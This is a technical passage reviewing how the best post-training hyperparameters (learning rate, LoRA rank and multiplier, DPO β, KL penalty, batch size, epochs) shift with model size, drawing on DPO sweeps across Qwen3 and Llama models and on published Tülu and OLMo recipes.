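The empirical alternative is to tune several small models, fit a line to their best learning rates and extend it to larger models. The line is usually $\log \eta^* = a \log D + b \log N + c$, where $\eta^*$ is the best learning rate, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $N$ is the number of parameters. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, tested this formula by pretraining models of 22 to 707 million parameters on 5 to 100 billion tokens. The line fitted well over short ranges, but at the largest scales the best rate was higher than the line predicted.

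Their explanation starts from normalization layers, which make a network's output independent of the overall size of many weight matrices. The size of a step therefore matters relative to the norm of the weights, and they call this ratio the effective learning rate. Under AdamW, updates increase the norm and weight decay reduces it until the two balance, which takes on the order of $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\lambda$ is now the weight decay. The effective rate is proportional to $\eta$ before the balance is reached and to $\sqrt{\eta}$ afterward. Longer runs favor lower learning rates, which delay the balance. Before the balance, a given cut in the effective rate requires a smaller cut in $\eta$, so the line bends upward.

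Yang and colleagues estimate that, because of this error, a run at the predicted rate would need 17% more training to match one at the best rate, when the fits used 13% of the target run's compute. Fitting the effective rate instead reduced this to 1.2%. Both figures come from extrapolating over data at the full model size. Extrapolating from smaller models, with fits that used 21% of the target run's compute, gave 7.9% and 2.2%, respectively.

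By the same formula, post-training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a weight decay of 0.1 would take about 5 million steps to reach the balance, so the weights keep practically the length that pretraining gave them. The effective rate is $\eta$ times the size of Adam's update, divided by that length. If one checkpoint's weights are twice as long as another's, it needs twice the learning rate to get the same relative change. A line fitted across model sizes does not account for this difference in length.

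### LoRA's rank and multiplier

*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, by Chen, Villar and Hayou, presents a theory of LoRA fine-tuning called Maximal-Update Adaptation. The theory is used to find the learning rate that keeps the change in a layer's output from vanishing or exploding as both the width $n$ and the rank $r$ grow. To keep the mathematics tractable, the analysis assumes that one LoRA layer is trained on one example for a fixed number of steps, and it replaces Adam with updates of size $\eta$ whose direction depends only on each gradient's sign.

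The multiplier in front of $BA$ is $s = \alpha/r$. In the usual set-up, $A$ starts random and $B$ starts at zero. After a step or so, the entries of $B$ are about the size of the learning rate $\eta$. The changes to $A$ add up over $n$ inputs, so each of its $r$ outputs moves by about $\eta n$. $B$ then sums over those $r$ outputs, and the layer's output changes by about $s \cdot r \cdot \eta \cdot \eta n$. Keeping this change constant requires $\eta \propto 1/\sqrt{s\,r\,n}$. If $B$ starts random instead, and $s$ is constant, the best learning rate scales as $1/n$.

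| Set-up | Multiplier $s$ | Best learning rate scales as |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, $A$ random | constant | $n^{-1/2}\, r^{-1/2}$ |
| LoRA, $A$ random | $1/\sqrt{r}$ | $n^{-1/2}\, r^{-1/4}$ |
| LoRA, $A$ random | $1/r$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| LoRA, $B$ random | constant | $n^{-1}$ |
| Full fine-tuning | none | $n^{-1}$ |

In the table, the best learning rate either does not depend on rank or falls as the inverse square root or inverse fourth root of the rank. With a constant multiplier $s$, quadrupling the rank halves the best learning rate. With $s = \alpha/r$ and $\alpha$ fixed, the multiplier shrinks as the rank grows, which cancels this effect. Raising $\alpha$ in proportion to the rank keeps $s$ constant, so the best learning rate depends on rank again.

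Width matters more for comparisons across model sizes. If the width quadruples, the best learning rate for full fine-tuning falls to a quarter, while the best rate for ordinary LoRA falls only to a half. The ratio between them doubles, so the rule of thumb that LoRA needs ten times the rate of full fine-tuning can't be exact at every size. Reusing even carefully tuned rates from a small model on a larger one can therefore reverse the two methods' ranking.

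The experiments in the LoRA study support the rank rules well. Across ranks from 4 to 1,024 in several language and vision models, the best learning rates moved or stayed put roughly as predicted. The evidence on width is less direct because the main sweeps change the rank within one model at a time rather than comparing widths within a model family. According to the study, matching exponents are necessary for a learning rate to transfer from LoRA to full fine-tuning, but they do not guarantee it. A learning rate that was too low mainly slowed supervised fine-tuning, but in the study's reinforcement learning tests with GRPO, it substantially reduced the final reward.

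### β in DPO

How β acts on a DPO run follows from differentiating the loss. For one pair of answers, let the margin $m$ be the preferred answer's log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ minus the rejected answer's. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and since the derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(-z)$,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

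The reference model is frozen, so it contributes to $m$ but not to the bracket. Training starts at $m = 0$, where the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ is $\beta/2$. The weight falls to half of this at $m = \ln 3/\beta \approx 1.1/\beta$, and to a tenth at $m \approx 2.9/\beta$.

| β | Weight at the start | Margin at half the weight | Margin at a tenth of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 110 | 294 |
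| 0.1 | 0.05 | 11 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 5.9 |

A pair therefore keeps influencing the model until its margin is about ten times as large at a β of 0.01 as at 0.1. These margins are sums over whole answers. If both answers have 200 tokens, a margin of 11 requires a shift of only about 0.03 per token in each, up for the preferred answer and down for the rejected one. SimPO uses per-token averages, so at a β of 0.1 its weight would halve only once the average gap had widened by 11 or more per token, which no reasonable model reaches. The weight would therefore barely fall as training widened the gap.

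Model size does not appear in the formula, but it affects how quickly a run reaches these margins. A wider model at the same learning rate changes its outputs more with each step, by the argument about adding up $n$ changes. It should therefore saturate earlier, so the best combination of learning rate and β can shift even if the data and number of steps stay the same. This is an inference from the width argument; neither μP nor Maximal-Update Adaptation analyzes the DPO loss.

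### The ratio of learning rate to β

The ratio $\eta/\beta$ roughly indicates how far DPO moves a model from its reference. With plain gradient descent, β would also scale the size of each step. Adam removes this effect because multiplying the whole loss by a constant leaves Adam's updates almost unchanged. A lower β then matters only because preference pairs keep their weight in the gradient for longer.

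Suppose that the margins respond linearly to changes in the weights. The loss depends on the margin only through $\beta m$, and Adam's steps have size $\eta$, so after a fixed number of steps the margin has the form

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\,F(\eta\beta)$$

for some function $F$ that depends on the model and the data. In a short run no pair saturates, $F$ is proportional to its argument and $m \propto \eta$, so β drops out. In a long run on inconsistent preferences, $F$ levels off. If people prefer one answer three times out of four, for example, the loss is lowest at $m = 1.1/\beta$ whatever the learning rate. Between these extremes there is a range where $F$ grows roughly like a square root, and there $m \propto \sqrt{\eta/\beta}$.

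Drift increases with a higher learning rate $\eta$ or a lower $\beta$, so $\eta/\beta$ correctly gives the direction of change, but it is exact only in the middle range. The ratio is also unreliable for comparing drift across model sizes, because $F$ differs between models. The same $\eta/\beta$ can produce little drift at 1B and a lot at 7B.

### The KL penalty

The exact solution on which DPO relies also shows what the KL coefficient does in reinforcement learning. For one prompt, define

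$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this definition for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its best value, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then renormalized.

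At a given KL coefficient $\beta$, the optimal policy's divergence from the reference model depends on how good the reference model already is. For example, suppose a mathematics question has reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference model answers it correctly with probability $p$. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value from *DeepSeekMath*, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 7×10¹⁰, so the optimal policy is almost always right and its KL divergence from the reference model is very nearly $\ln(1/p)$. This is 2.3 for a small model that solves the question 10% of the time and 0.5 for a larger one that solves it 60% of the time. The small model's optimal policy therefore diverges more than four times as far at the same coefficient.

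When the coefficient β is large compared with the differences in reward, the divergence is approximately the variance of the reward over the reference model's answers, divided by $2\beta^2$. This variance also changes with model size. Scores from learned reward models have no natural unit, and doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. If a study trains a new reward model for each policy size, the same β may therefore constrain some policies more tightly than others.

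These formulas describe the optimum, but a real run stops before reaching it. How far the model has drifted by then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as the penalty coefficient. With a weak penalty, the learning rate and number of steps may matter more than the coefficient, and when the coefficient is zero, as in Li's runs, they limit the drift instead.

### Batch size

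Averaging the gradient over $B$ examples divides its variance by $B$. While noise dominates, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps needed. Once the gradient is accurate, more examples add little. The critical batch size is roughly where this transition happens.

It also determines how the best learning rate responds to batch size. Filatov, Ebert and colleagues (2024), in *Time Transfer*, fitted pretraining runs with

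$$\eta^*(B) = \frac{\eta_{\mathrm{crit}}}{\sqrt{B/B_{\mathrm{crit}}} + \sqrt{B_{\mathrm{crit}}/B}}$$

The best learning rate for batch size $B$ rises as $\sqrt{B}$ below the critical batch size and falls as $1/\sqrt{B}$ above it. In models with 32 to 354 million parameters, trained on up to 275 billion tokens, the critical batch size grew about in proportion to the number of training tokens but did not change significantly with model width under μP. As the token budget grew 128-fold, the best learning rate fell fourfold with small batches and rose by up to fourfold with large ones.

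This suggests that sharing a batch size across model sizes is safer than sharing a learning rate, provided that the amount of data is the same. But these runs used μP and started from random weights, and the analogy fails for reinforcement learning, where the number of groups a model learns from depends on its success rate. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, because every advantage is zero. With groups of eight, a model that solves 1% of attempts at each question gets a group with both right and wrong answers only 8% of the time, while a model that solves half gets one 99% of the time. At the same nominal batch size, the second model learns from about thirteen times as many groups.

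### Epochs

Larger models may need fewer epochs because they have more capacity to memorize and can fit each example in fewer passes, after which more passes teach them the particular answers rather than the skill. A shared epoch count could then undertrain the small model and overfit the large one. *Tensor Programs V* warns that the best regularization settings depend on both model size and data size. The number of epochs acts partly as regularization, so we should not expect a rule based on model size alone to predict its best value.

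The argument gives the direction of the change but no exponent, and other training choices can cancel the effect. A lower learning rate slows memorization, so a large model at its own best rate may tolerate as many passes as a small one. LoRA can also offset the effect by restricting what the model can change. Larger models may also generalize better from the same examples, which would make a close fit to the training data less harmful. Maximal-Update Adaptation assumes a fixed number of steps, and *Tensor Programs V* deals mainly with training loss, which cannot reveal overfitting. Determining how the best number of passes changes with model size requires held-out scores for several epoch counts at each size.

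## DPO sweeps from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

The width argument predicts that the best learning rate falls as models grow, but not by how much in a particular model family, and it doesn't cover β. Mahadik and colleagues measured how far the best values of both settings move with model size in DPO. They trained five sizes of one model family on the same preference data and, within each size, changed only the learning rate and β. They used no other method, so their results don't show whether another method's best settings move differently.

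### The grid, the benchmarks and the cost

The models were Alibaba's Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each went through supervised fine-tuning on 1.9 million examples at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵, and the resulting checkpoint was both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. DPO then ran for one epoch on about 259,000 preference pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). With a batch size of 128, each run took about 2,031 steps.

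The researchers tested the same nine settings at every size, combining learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 2×10⁻⁶ and 4×10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then extended the grid where other values seemed to work better. The two smallest models each got one extra setting, a learning rate of 8×10⁻⁶ with a β of 0.01. The three larger models each got between six and nine extra settings, including learning rates as low as 4×10⁻⁷ at 4B and 8B and 8×10⁻⁸ at 14B. The total was 70 settings across the five sizes.

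The sweeps used eleven benchmarks. In the four chat benchmarks (Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and a chess-style Elo rating), another language model judges the trained model's answers against an opponent's. Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B separately scored every chat answer, and the main results use Qwen's scores. The seven static benchmarks have fixed answers or rules that a program can check. They cover science, school mathematics, everyday reasoning, truthfulness and compliance with formatting instructions.

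The study used 11,849 H100 GPU-hours, including 3,395 for evaluation and some for smaller experiments on Llama models and a second dataset. A 14B run took about 165 GPU-hours on average, and a 0.6B run about 23. Tuning two settings for a single method at 14B therefore takes nearly 1,500 GPU-hours on even the nine-point grid, excluding evaluation. This helps explain why so few comparisons of methods include such tuning.

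To combine benchmarks with different scales, Mahadik and colleagues standardized each one over the settings tested at a given size and averaged the results:

$$Z_G = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{b \in G} \frac{x_b - \mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

Here $x_b$ is a setting's score on benchmark $b$, $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation over the settings, and $G$ is the group of benchmarks. Seven of the eleven benchmarks are static, so they have seven elevenths of the weight in the score over all eleven. Dividing by $\sigma_b$ gives a benchmark the same weight as the others even if the settings barely differ on it and much of the spread may be noise.

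### The best settings at each size

Each cell gives the learning rate and β of the best observed setting. An arrow marks a learning rate at the top (↑) or bottom (↓) of the tested range.

| Model | Chat benchmarks | Static benchmarks | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8×10⁻⁶ ↑, 0.01 | 4×10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 4×10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 1.7B | 4×10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8×10⁻⁶ ↑, 0.01 | 8×10⁻⁶ ↑, 0.01 |
| 4B | 4×10⁻⁷ ↓, 0.01 | 2×10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 2×10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
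| 8B | 4×10⁻⁷ ↓, 0.01 | 4×10⁻⁶ ↑, 0.01 | 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 14B | 4×10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4×10⁻⁶ ↑, 0.02 | 4×10⁻⁷, 0.01 |

On the chat benchmarks, the best learning rate falls from 8×10⁻⁶ at 0.6B to 4×10⁻⁷ at 4B and above. On all eleven benchmarks combined, it first rises from 4×10⁻⁶ to 8×10⁻⁶ and then falls to 4×10⁻⁷. On the static benchmarks, it does not fall steadily, and the two largest models did best at 4×10⁻⁶, the highest rate in their grids. At 8B, the best rate for static benchmarks is ten times the best rate for chat, so changing the benchmark at a fixed size can move the optimum as far as changing the model from 1.7B to 4B does on chat.

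Fourteen of the fifteen winners lie at an edge of the tested range in learning rate, β or both. A best setting at the edge is called a boundary optimum, and it leaves the true best value unknown. The exception is the 1.7B winner on chat, but even there the researchers tried no higher learning rate at the same β. On the score over all benchmarks, a β of 0.01 won at every size. This doesn't show that β can safely be shared across sizes, because 0.01 was the lowest value in the grid, and the true best values could all be lower and differ from one another.

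An earlier set of runs gives some support for low values of β. In those runs, a search algorithm tuned learning rate and β to minimize the loss on held-out preference pairs. It could set β as high as 1 but settled on values between 0.011 and 0.064. These runs started from differently trained checkpoints, though. The search also could not go below 0.01 (0.05 for the smallest model), so it doesn't show how low β can usefully go either.

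The 0.6B result on chat is the least reliable. At the four larger sizes, the two judges ranked the nine shared settings almost identically, with a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ, which runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for opposite ones) of at least 0.90. At 0.6B it was −0.27, possibly because the small model's answers differed too little for the judges to distinguish. In the quadratic surfaces that Mahadik and colleagues fitted to the chat scores, the best rate is also lower at 0.6B than at 1.7B, contrary to the table. From 1.7B to 14B, both the fitted and the observed best rates fall overall.

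That fall is larger than expected from width alone. The hidden layers of Qwen3 have 2,048 units at 1.7B and 5,120 at 14B, so a rate proportional to $1/n$ would fall by a factor of 2.5. The observed best rate falls tenfold on chat and twentyfold on all benchmarks. The rates in the grid mostly differ by a factor of two, so each estimate could easily be off by that much, but most of the gap would remain. The chat optimum also drops tenfold between 1.7B and 4B, where width grows by only a quarter. Something other than width must matter here, such as differences in pretraining or in the effects of supervised fine-tuning, or the best rate at one size may come from a single lucky run.

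### Why the ranking of settings reverses

The nine shared settings can be ranked from best to worst at each size to test whether the order holds across sizes. On chat benchmarks, the models fall into two groups. The rank correlation between 0.6B and 1.7B is 0.70, and the correlations among 4B, 8B and 14B range from 0.48 to 0.82. All six correlations between a small model and a large one are negative, from −0.72 to −0.13, so a setting that ranks high on a small model tends to rank low on a large one.

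A change in the best learning rate with model size is enough to produce this pattern. The shared rates run from 10⁻⁶ to 4×10⁻⁶. The two small models have their best chat rate at or above the top of that range, so their scores should mostly rise with the learning rate within it. The three larger models have theirs below the range, so their scores should mostly fall. The two response curves can have the same shape and still give opposite orderings, because the grid covers the left side of one peak and the right side of the other. A grid centered on each model's own optimum might show good agreement.

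The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With nine settings, two unrelated rankings correlate beyond ±0.7 about one time in twenty, and only the strongest of the six correlations is that large. Neighboring settings also tend to get similar scores, so they provide less information than nine independent points would. The 0.6B rankings also depend on the judge. The shift in the best observed rates, which comes from the wider grids, supports the same division into small and large models.

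On the score over all eleven benchmarks, the small models' orderings of the settings still correlate negatively with the large models' orderings (−0.78 to −0.25), but the large models' orderings mostly no longer agree with each other. The 4B and 8B orderings still correlate at 0.67, but the 14B ordering correlates only weakly with the 4B ordering (0.23) and practically not at all with the 8B ordering (−0.02). One likely reason is that the static benchmarks favor different settings, so a shift in any one of them can change which setting has the best average. The average correlation between two static benchmarks' rankings of the settings was between −0.10 and 0.27, depending on model size, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for two chat benchmarks.

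### Reusing a setting at another size

Rank correlation describes the whole ordering of settings, but a researcher who copies a setting from one model size to another copies only the best one. Mahadik and colleagues therefore took the best of the nine shared settings at each size and measured its normalized regret at every other size, using the score over all eleven benchmarks. A regret of 0 means the setting was also the best of the nine at the other size, and 1 means it was the worst.

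A learning rate of 4×10⁻⁶ with a β of 0.01 was the best shared setting at both 0.6B and 1.7B. At 4B, the same setting was practically the worst choice, with a regret of 0.997, but at 8B its regret was only 0.287. The difference in model size therefore doesn't predict the regret, and a smooth decline in the best learning rate as models grow cannot explain why regret was highest at 4B.

The best settings at 1.7B, 4B and 8B all use a β of 0.01 and differ only in learning rate, so the transfers to the 4B model also show how its performance changes with that rate.

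| Learning rate (β = 0.01) | Size at which it won | Normalized regret at 4B |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 8B | 0.028 |
| 2×10⁻⁶ | 4B | 0 |
| 4×10⁻⁶ | 1.7B | 0.997 |

Halving the best learning rate hardly reduces performance, while doubling it loses nearly all the gain available from choosing among the nine settings. These figures rule out a symmetric curve centered on 2×10⁻⁶. Performance falls more steeply above the best rate than below it, as in the LoRA runs of Lee and colleagues. If the best rate falls with model size, a rate copied from a small model to a large one, as researchers normally do, will be on the steep side of the large model's curve.

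Normalized regret shows how a setting compares with others in its grid, but not how much worse it makes the model. For the 4B model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which corresponds to the best one winning 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's entire gain over the supervised checkpoint was 176 points. The worst settings left the model below that checkpoint, so anyone who tested DPO at 4B with one of them would conclude that it does harm. If two methods were tuned only at 1.7B, and DPO's best learning rate fell with model size while the other method's stayed the same, an error this large could easily decide the comparison.

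### The same models on another preference dataset

The researchers repeated the nine shared settings at all five model sizes on UltraFeedback, an older preference dataset, with the same supervised checkpoints and benchmarks. The best settings shifted toward the opposite edge of the grid. These are the best shared settings for each dataset by score over all eleven benchmarks, with the regret from using each dataset's best setting on the other.

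| Model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4×10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4×10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4×10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4×10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2×10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4×10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4×10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4×10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, the best setting on each dataset is the worst on the other. On UltraFeedback, the highest learning rate in the grid, 4×10⁻⁶, performed best at every model size, so the best rate no longer declines as models grow. A sweep that included higher rates might still find a decline.

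The two experiments also differ in run length. With 60,000 preference pairs, the same batch size and one epoch, the UltraFeedback runs had about 469 steps, less than a quarter as many as the Dolci runs. Shorter runs generally need higher learning rates to move the model equally far. At 8B, the best learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is 0.0020 on Dolci and 0.0019 on UltraFeedback. The match may be a coincidence, because the best UltraFeedback setting is at the edge of the sweep, but it suggests that run length explains part of the shift in learning rate. Run length doesn't explain the change in β. When preference pairs are far from saturated, β has little influence on an Adam run, so the better result at 0.04 could come from the new data or from noise.

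Settings tuned on one dataset may not suit another, which complicates studies of model size. If a researcher fixed a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.01 at every size, the 8B and 14B models would get their best shared setting on Dolci but their worst on UltraFeedback. A reversal between two methods could then appear on one dataset and not the other, even with the same models and code.

### Choosing settings by validation loss

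Validation loss, the DPO loss on held-out preference pairs, was a poor criterion for choosing settings, though it takes much less compute than running eleven benchmarks. At each size, Mahadik and colleagues picked the setting with the lowest validation loss and checked its benchmark scores. Averaged over the five sizes, the normalized regret was 0.62 on chat, 0.50 on static benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat score.

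Part of the problem is that β appears in the loss, so losses at different values of β aren't on the same scale. Comparing learning rates only within each β did not fix this, as the rank correlation between low loss and a high score on all benchmarks then ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B. The share of training pairs that the model orders correctly does not depend on the scale of β, and its correlation with benchmark scores was 0.95 at 0.6B and 1.00 at 1.7B. At the three larger sizes, the correlations were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11. A researcher who validated this measure on the small models would have had good reason to use it on the large ones, where it would have led to bad choices.

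The earlier search that minimized validation loss selected much higher learning rates than those that did best on the benchmarks. At 1.7B, it selected 4.7×10⁻⁵, a setting that ranked 16th of 18 on chat. At 14B, it selected 4.4×10⁻⁶, almost an elevenfold drop. So the selected learning rate falls from 1.7B to 14B whether the criterion is validation loss or chat scores, although the two criteria give rates that differ by about a factor of ten.

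A study that tunes each method at each size can still produce a spurious reversal if it tunes on the wrong measure. Methods with different losses don't have directly comparable validation losses, so the natural choice is to tune on the benchmark that ranks the methods, ideally with separate questions for tuning and for the final comparison.

### Llama models

The Llama experiments used the nine shared settings on Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B and on Llama 3.1 at 8B. The best learning rate for chat fell from 4×10⁻⁶ at 1B to 2×10⁻⁶ at 3B and 10⁻⁶ at 8B, the same direction as for Qwen3. The 1B and 8B values are the top and bottom of the grid, so the true decline could be steeper. But on all eleven benchmarks, the best rate rose from 2×10⁻⁶ at 1B to 4×10⁻⁶ at 3B and 8B. The 8B model also belongs to an earlier release than the other two, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of size from that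 of version.

DPO settings did not transfer reliably between similarly sized models from different families, so size alone is apparently not enough to choose them. The rank correlation of the nine settings on all benchmarks was 0.67 between Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, −0.67 between Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and −0.40 between the two 8B models.

At 8B, AlpacaEval tended to rank the Llama settings in the opposite order from the other three chat benchmarks. Its correlations with them ranged from −0.17 to −0.42, while the other three correlated with each other at 0.87 or higher. AlpacaEval's judge answers with a single token and no explanation, which the researchers hypothesize might make it more sensitive to wording. Leaving AlpacaEval out did not change the winning setting.

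### One seed, one loss and a fixed recipe

Each setting was trained only once, so how much its score would vary with the random seed is unknown. The researchers resampled the benchmarks and found that the winner on chat usually stayed the same, in 52% to 94% of resamples depending on model size. This tests sensitivity to the choice of benchmarks but does not measure training noise. The most dramatic transfer result depends on the isolated failure of 4×10⁻⁶ at 4B, a finding that a second seed could weaken. A broad pattern, such as the lower chat rates for the three larger Qwen3 models, is harder to attribute to one unlucky run.

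The study used the same supervised fine-tuning learning rate, 3×10⁻⁵, at every size so that differences in DPO would not come from separately tuned starting points. The researchers had tried five rates and found that the ranking varied with size, with only 5×10⁻⁴ consistently poor. Fixing the rate was reasonable, but some sizes may have started DPO from a better-suited checkpoint than others, which could shift the best DPO rate. Batch size and epoch count were also fixed. Doubling the batch size or adding an epoch would probably move every optimum in the table, perhaps by different amounts at different sizes.

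The study shows that the ranking of hyperparameter settings can change with model size. It used only the standard DPO loss, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of post-training methods also changes.

### DPO settings in published recipes

Developers who release models with full training details provide more evidence, although they tune to get a good model, not to measure a trend. Ai2 has published DPO settings in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), which describes the Tülu 2 models, and in *Tulu 3* (2024), *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025). *SmolTulu* (Alrashed, 2024) adapts the Tülu 3 recipe to a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

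| Recipe | Model size | DPO learning rate | Rates compared at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Camels in a Changing Climate* | all, up to 70B | 5×10⁻⁷ | none listed |
| *Tulu 3* | 8B | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ and 5×10⁻⁷ |
| *Tulu 3* | 70B | 2×10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ to 5×10⁻⁷ |
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | 7B | 10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | 13B | 8×10⁻⁷ | 5×10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | 32B | 2×10⁻⁶ | 8×10⁻⁷ to 2.5×10⁻⁶ |
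| *Olmo 3*, Instruct | 7B | 10⁻⁶ | swept, range not listed |
| *Olmo 3*, Think | 7B | 8×10⁻⁸ | swept, range not listed |
| *Olmo 3*, Think | 32B | 7×10⁻⁸ | swept, range not listed |
| Alrashed | 1.7B | 8×10⁻⁷ or 5×10⁻⁷ | these two |

The Tülu 2 developers halved the supervised fine-tuning learning rate for their 70B model but listed the same DPO learning rate, β and epoch count for every size. The first *OLMo* (2024) reused these DPO values. The Tülu 3 developers lowered the DPO learning rate at 70B because this was common practice in supervised fine-tuning of larger models, and then ran a small sweep. They used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length, with a β of 5. For a 200-token answer, this is equivalent to a β of 0.025 in the standard loss, within the range Mahadik and colleagues tested.

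The 70B sweep compared learning rates on two mixtures of preference data, and the average scores contain a reversal of their own.

| Learning rate at 70B | Mix 1 | Mix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5×10⁻⁷ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 2×10⁻⁷ | 71.17 | 74.35 |

At the 8B model's learning rate, the first mixture scores 1.6 points higher than the second. At the lower rate, the second leads by 3.2 points. With each mixture at its own best rate, the second leads by 1.6 points. If the developers had kept the 8B rate, they might have discarded the better dataset for their largest model. This comparison is between datasets at one model size, but reusing a learning rate from another size can also make two methods appear to switch rank.

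The number of epochs mattered just as much at 8B. In an early Tülu 3 experiment on UltraFeedback, three epochs of length-normalized DPO at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷ gave an average score of 53.4, below the starting checkpoint's 55.7. One epoch at the same rate and β gave 57.3. Three epochs at 10⁻⁷ gave 56.1, so lowering the rate recovered most of the points lost to the extra epochs.

In the OLMo 2 sweeps, the best learning rate fell slightly from 7B to 13B and then rose to 2×10⁻⁶ at 32B, so it did not decline steadily with size. The best 7B rate, 10⁻⁶, was the highest rate searched, and the developers tuned the 32B model later and on slightly different data. They also noted that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher learning rates than the Llama 3.1 models in the Tülu 3 recipe, so model family again matters as much as size.

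In Olmo 3, the DPO learning rate differs far more between two kinds of 7B model than between model sizes. The Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, and their rate is almost the same at 7B and 32B. The 7B Instruct model, which answers directly, uses a rate more than twelve times as high as the 7B Think model. Both 7B models use the same loss, β and batch size, but they start from different supervised checkpoints and train on different pairs. *GAW-PO* (2026) started from the same checkpoint as the 7B Instruct model and used a subset of its preference data, but with a modified loss and a rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times the Olmo 3 Instruct value.

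The selected learning rates vary less among models of similar size in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), which swept learning rate and β for each model. It selected a DPO rate of 10⁻⁷ for a Mistral 7B model and 3×10⁻⁷ for models from the Llama and OLMo families. This factor of three is still larger than the factor between the 8B and 70B learning rates in Tülu 3.

### A small model with a large ratio of rate to batch size

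Alrashed argued that small models need larger updates per example and used the ratio of learning rate to batch size as a guide. One SmolTulu version used a DPO learning rate of 8×10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 12, a ratio about 17 times that of Tülu 3 8B. The other used 5×10⁻⁷ and 32, about four times the Tülu 3 ratio.

Most of the factor of 17 comes from the batch size, which is almost eleven times smaller, while the learning rate is only 1.6 times as high. Under the square-root rule for small batches, a rate of 8×10⁻⁷ at a batch size of 12 corresponds to about 2.6×10⁻⁶ at 128, which is roughly five times the Tülu 3 rate. That difference is still large, and its direction is consistent with the Qwen3 sweep, but it is much less than a factor of 17. The rule comes from pretraining, so the conversion is approximate.

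The version with the higher ratio scored higher on school mathematics (51.6 against 44.7) and following instructions (67.7 against 56.6), while the other scored higher on the science questions of ARC (57.1 against 51.5). These gaps are weak evidence about DPO because the two versions also used very different settings in supervised fine-tuning, and nearly the same gaps existed before DPO began. At that point the higher-ratio version scored 49.0 against 42.8 in mathematics, 61.0 against 47.8 in following instructions, and 51.0 against 55.6 on ARC. Alrashed notes that limited computing power restricted the search and that a proper test would also vary the supervised checkpoint.

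*Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of post-training datasets, used the Tülu 3 DPO settings for both an 8B Llama model and SmolLM2-1.7B, the base model of SmolTulu. If the smaller model needs a higher learning rate, the paper compares the datasets under less suitable conditions at 1.7B.

### A loss-specific setting that changes with size

β and the learning rate may not be the only settings that move. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, extended DPO to use numerical ratings of the two answers as well as the preference between them. A new parameter, β₁, controls how much the loss relies on the ratings, and a smaller value means more reliance. They tried five values on Zephyr-7B, a model derived from Mistral 7B, and found 0.1 best. They then used this value for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B without further tuning.

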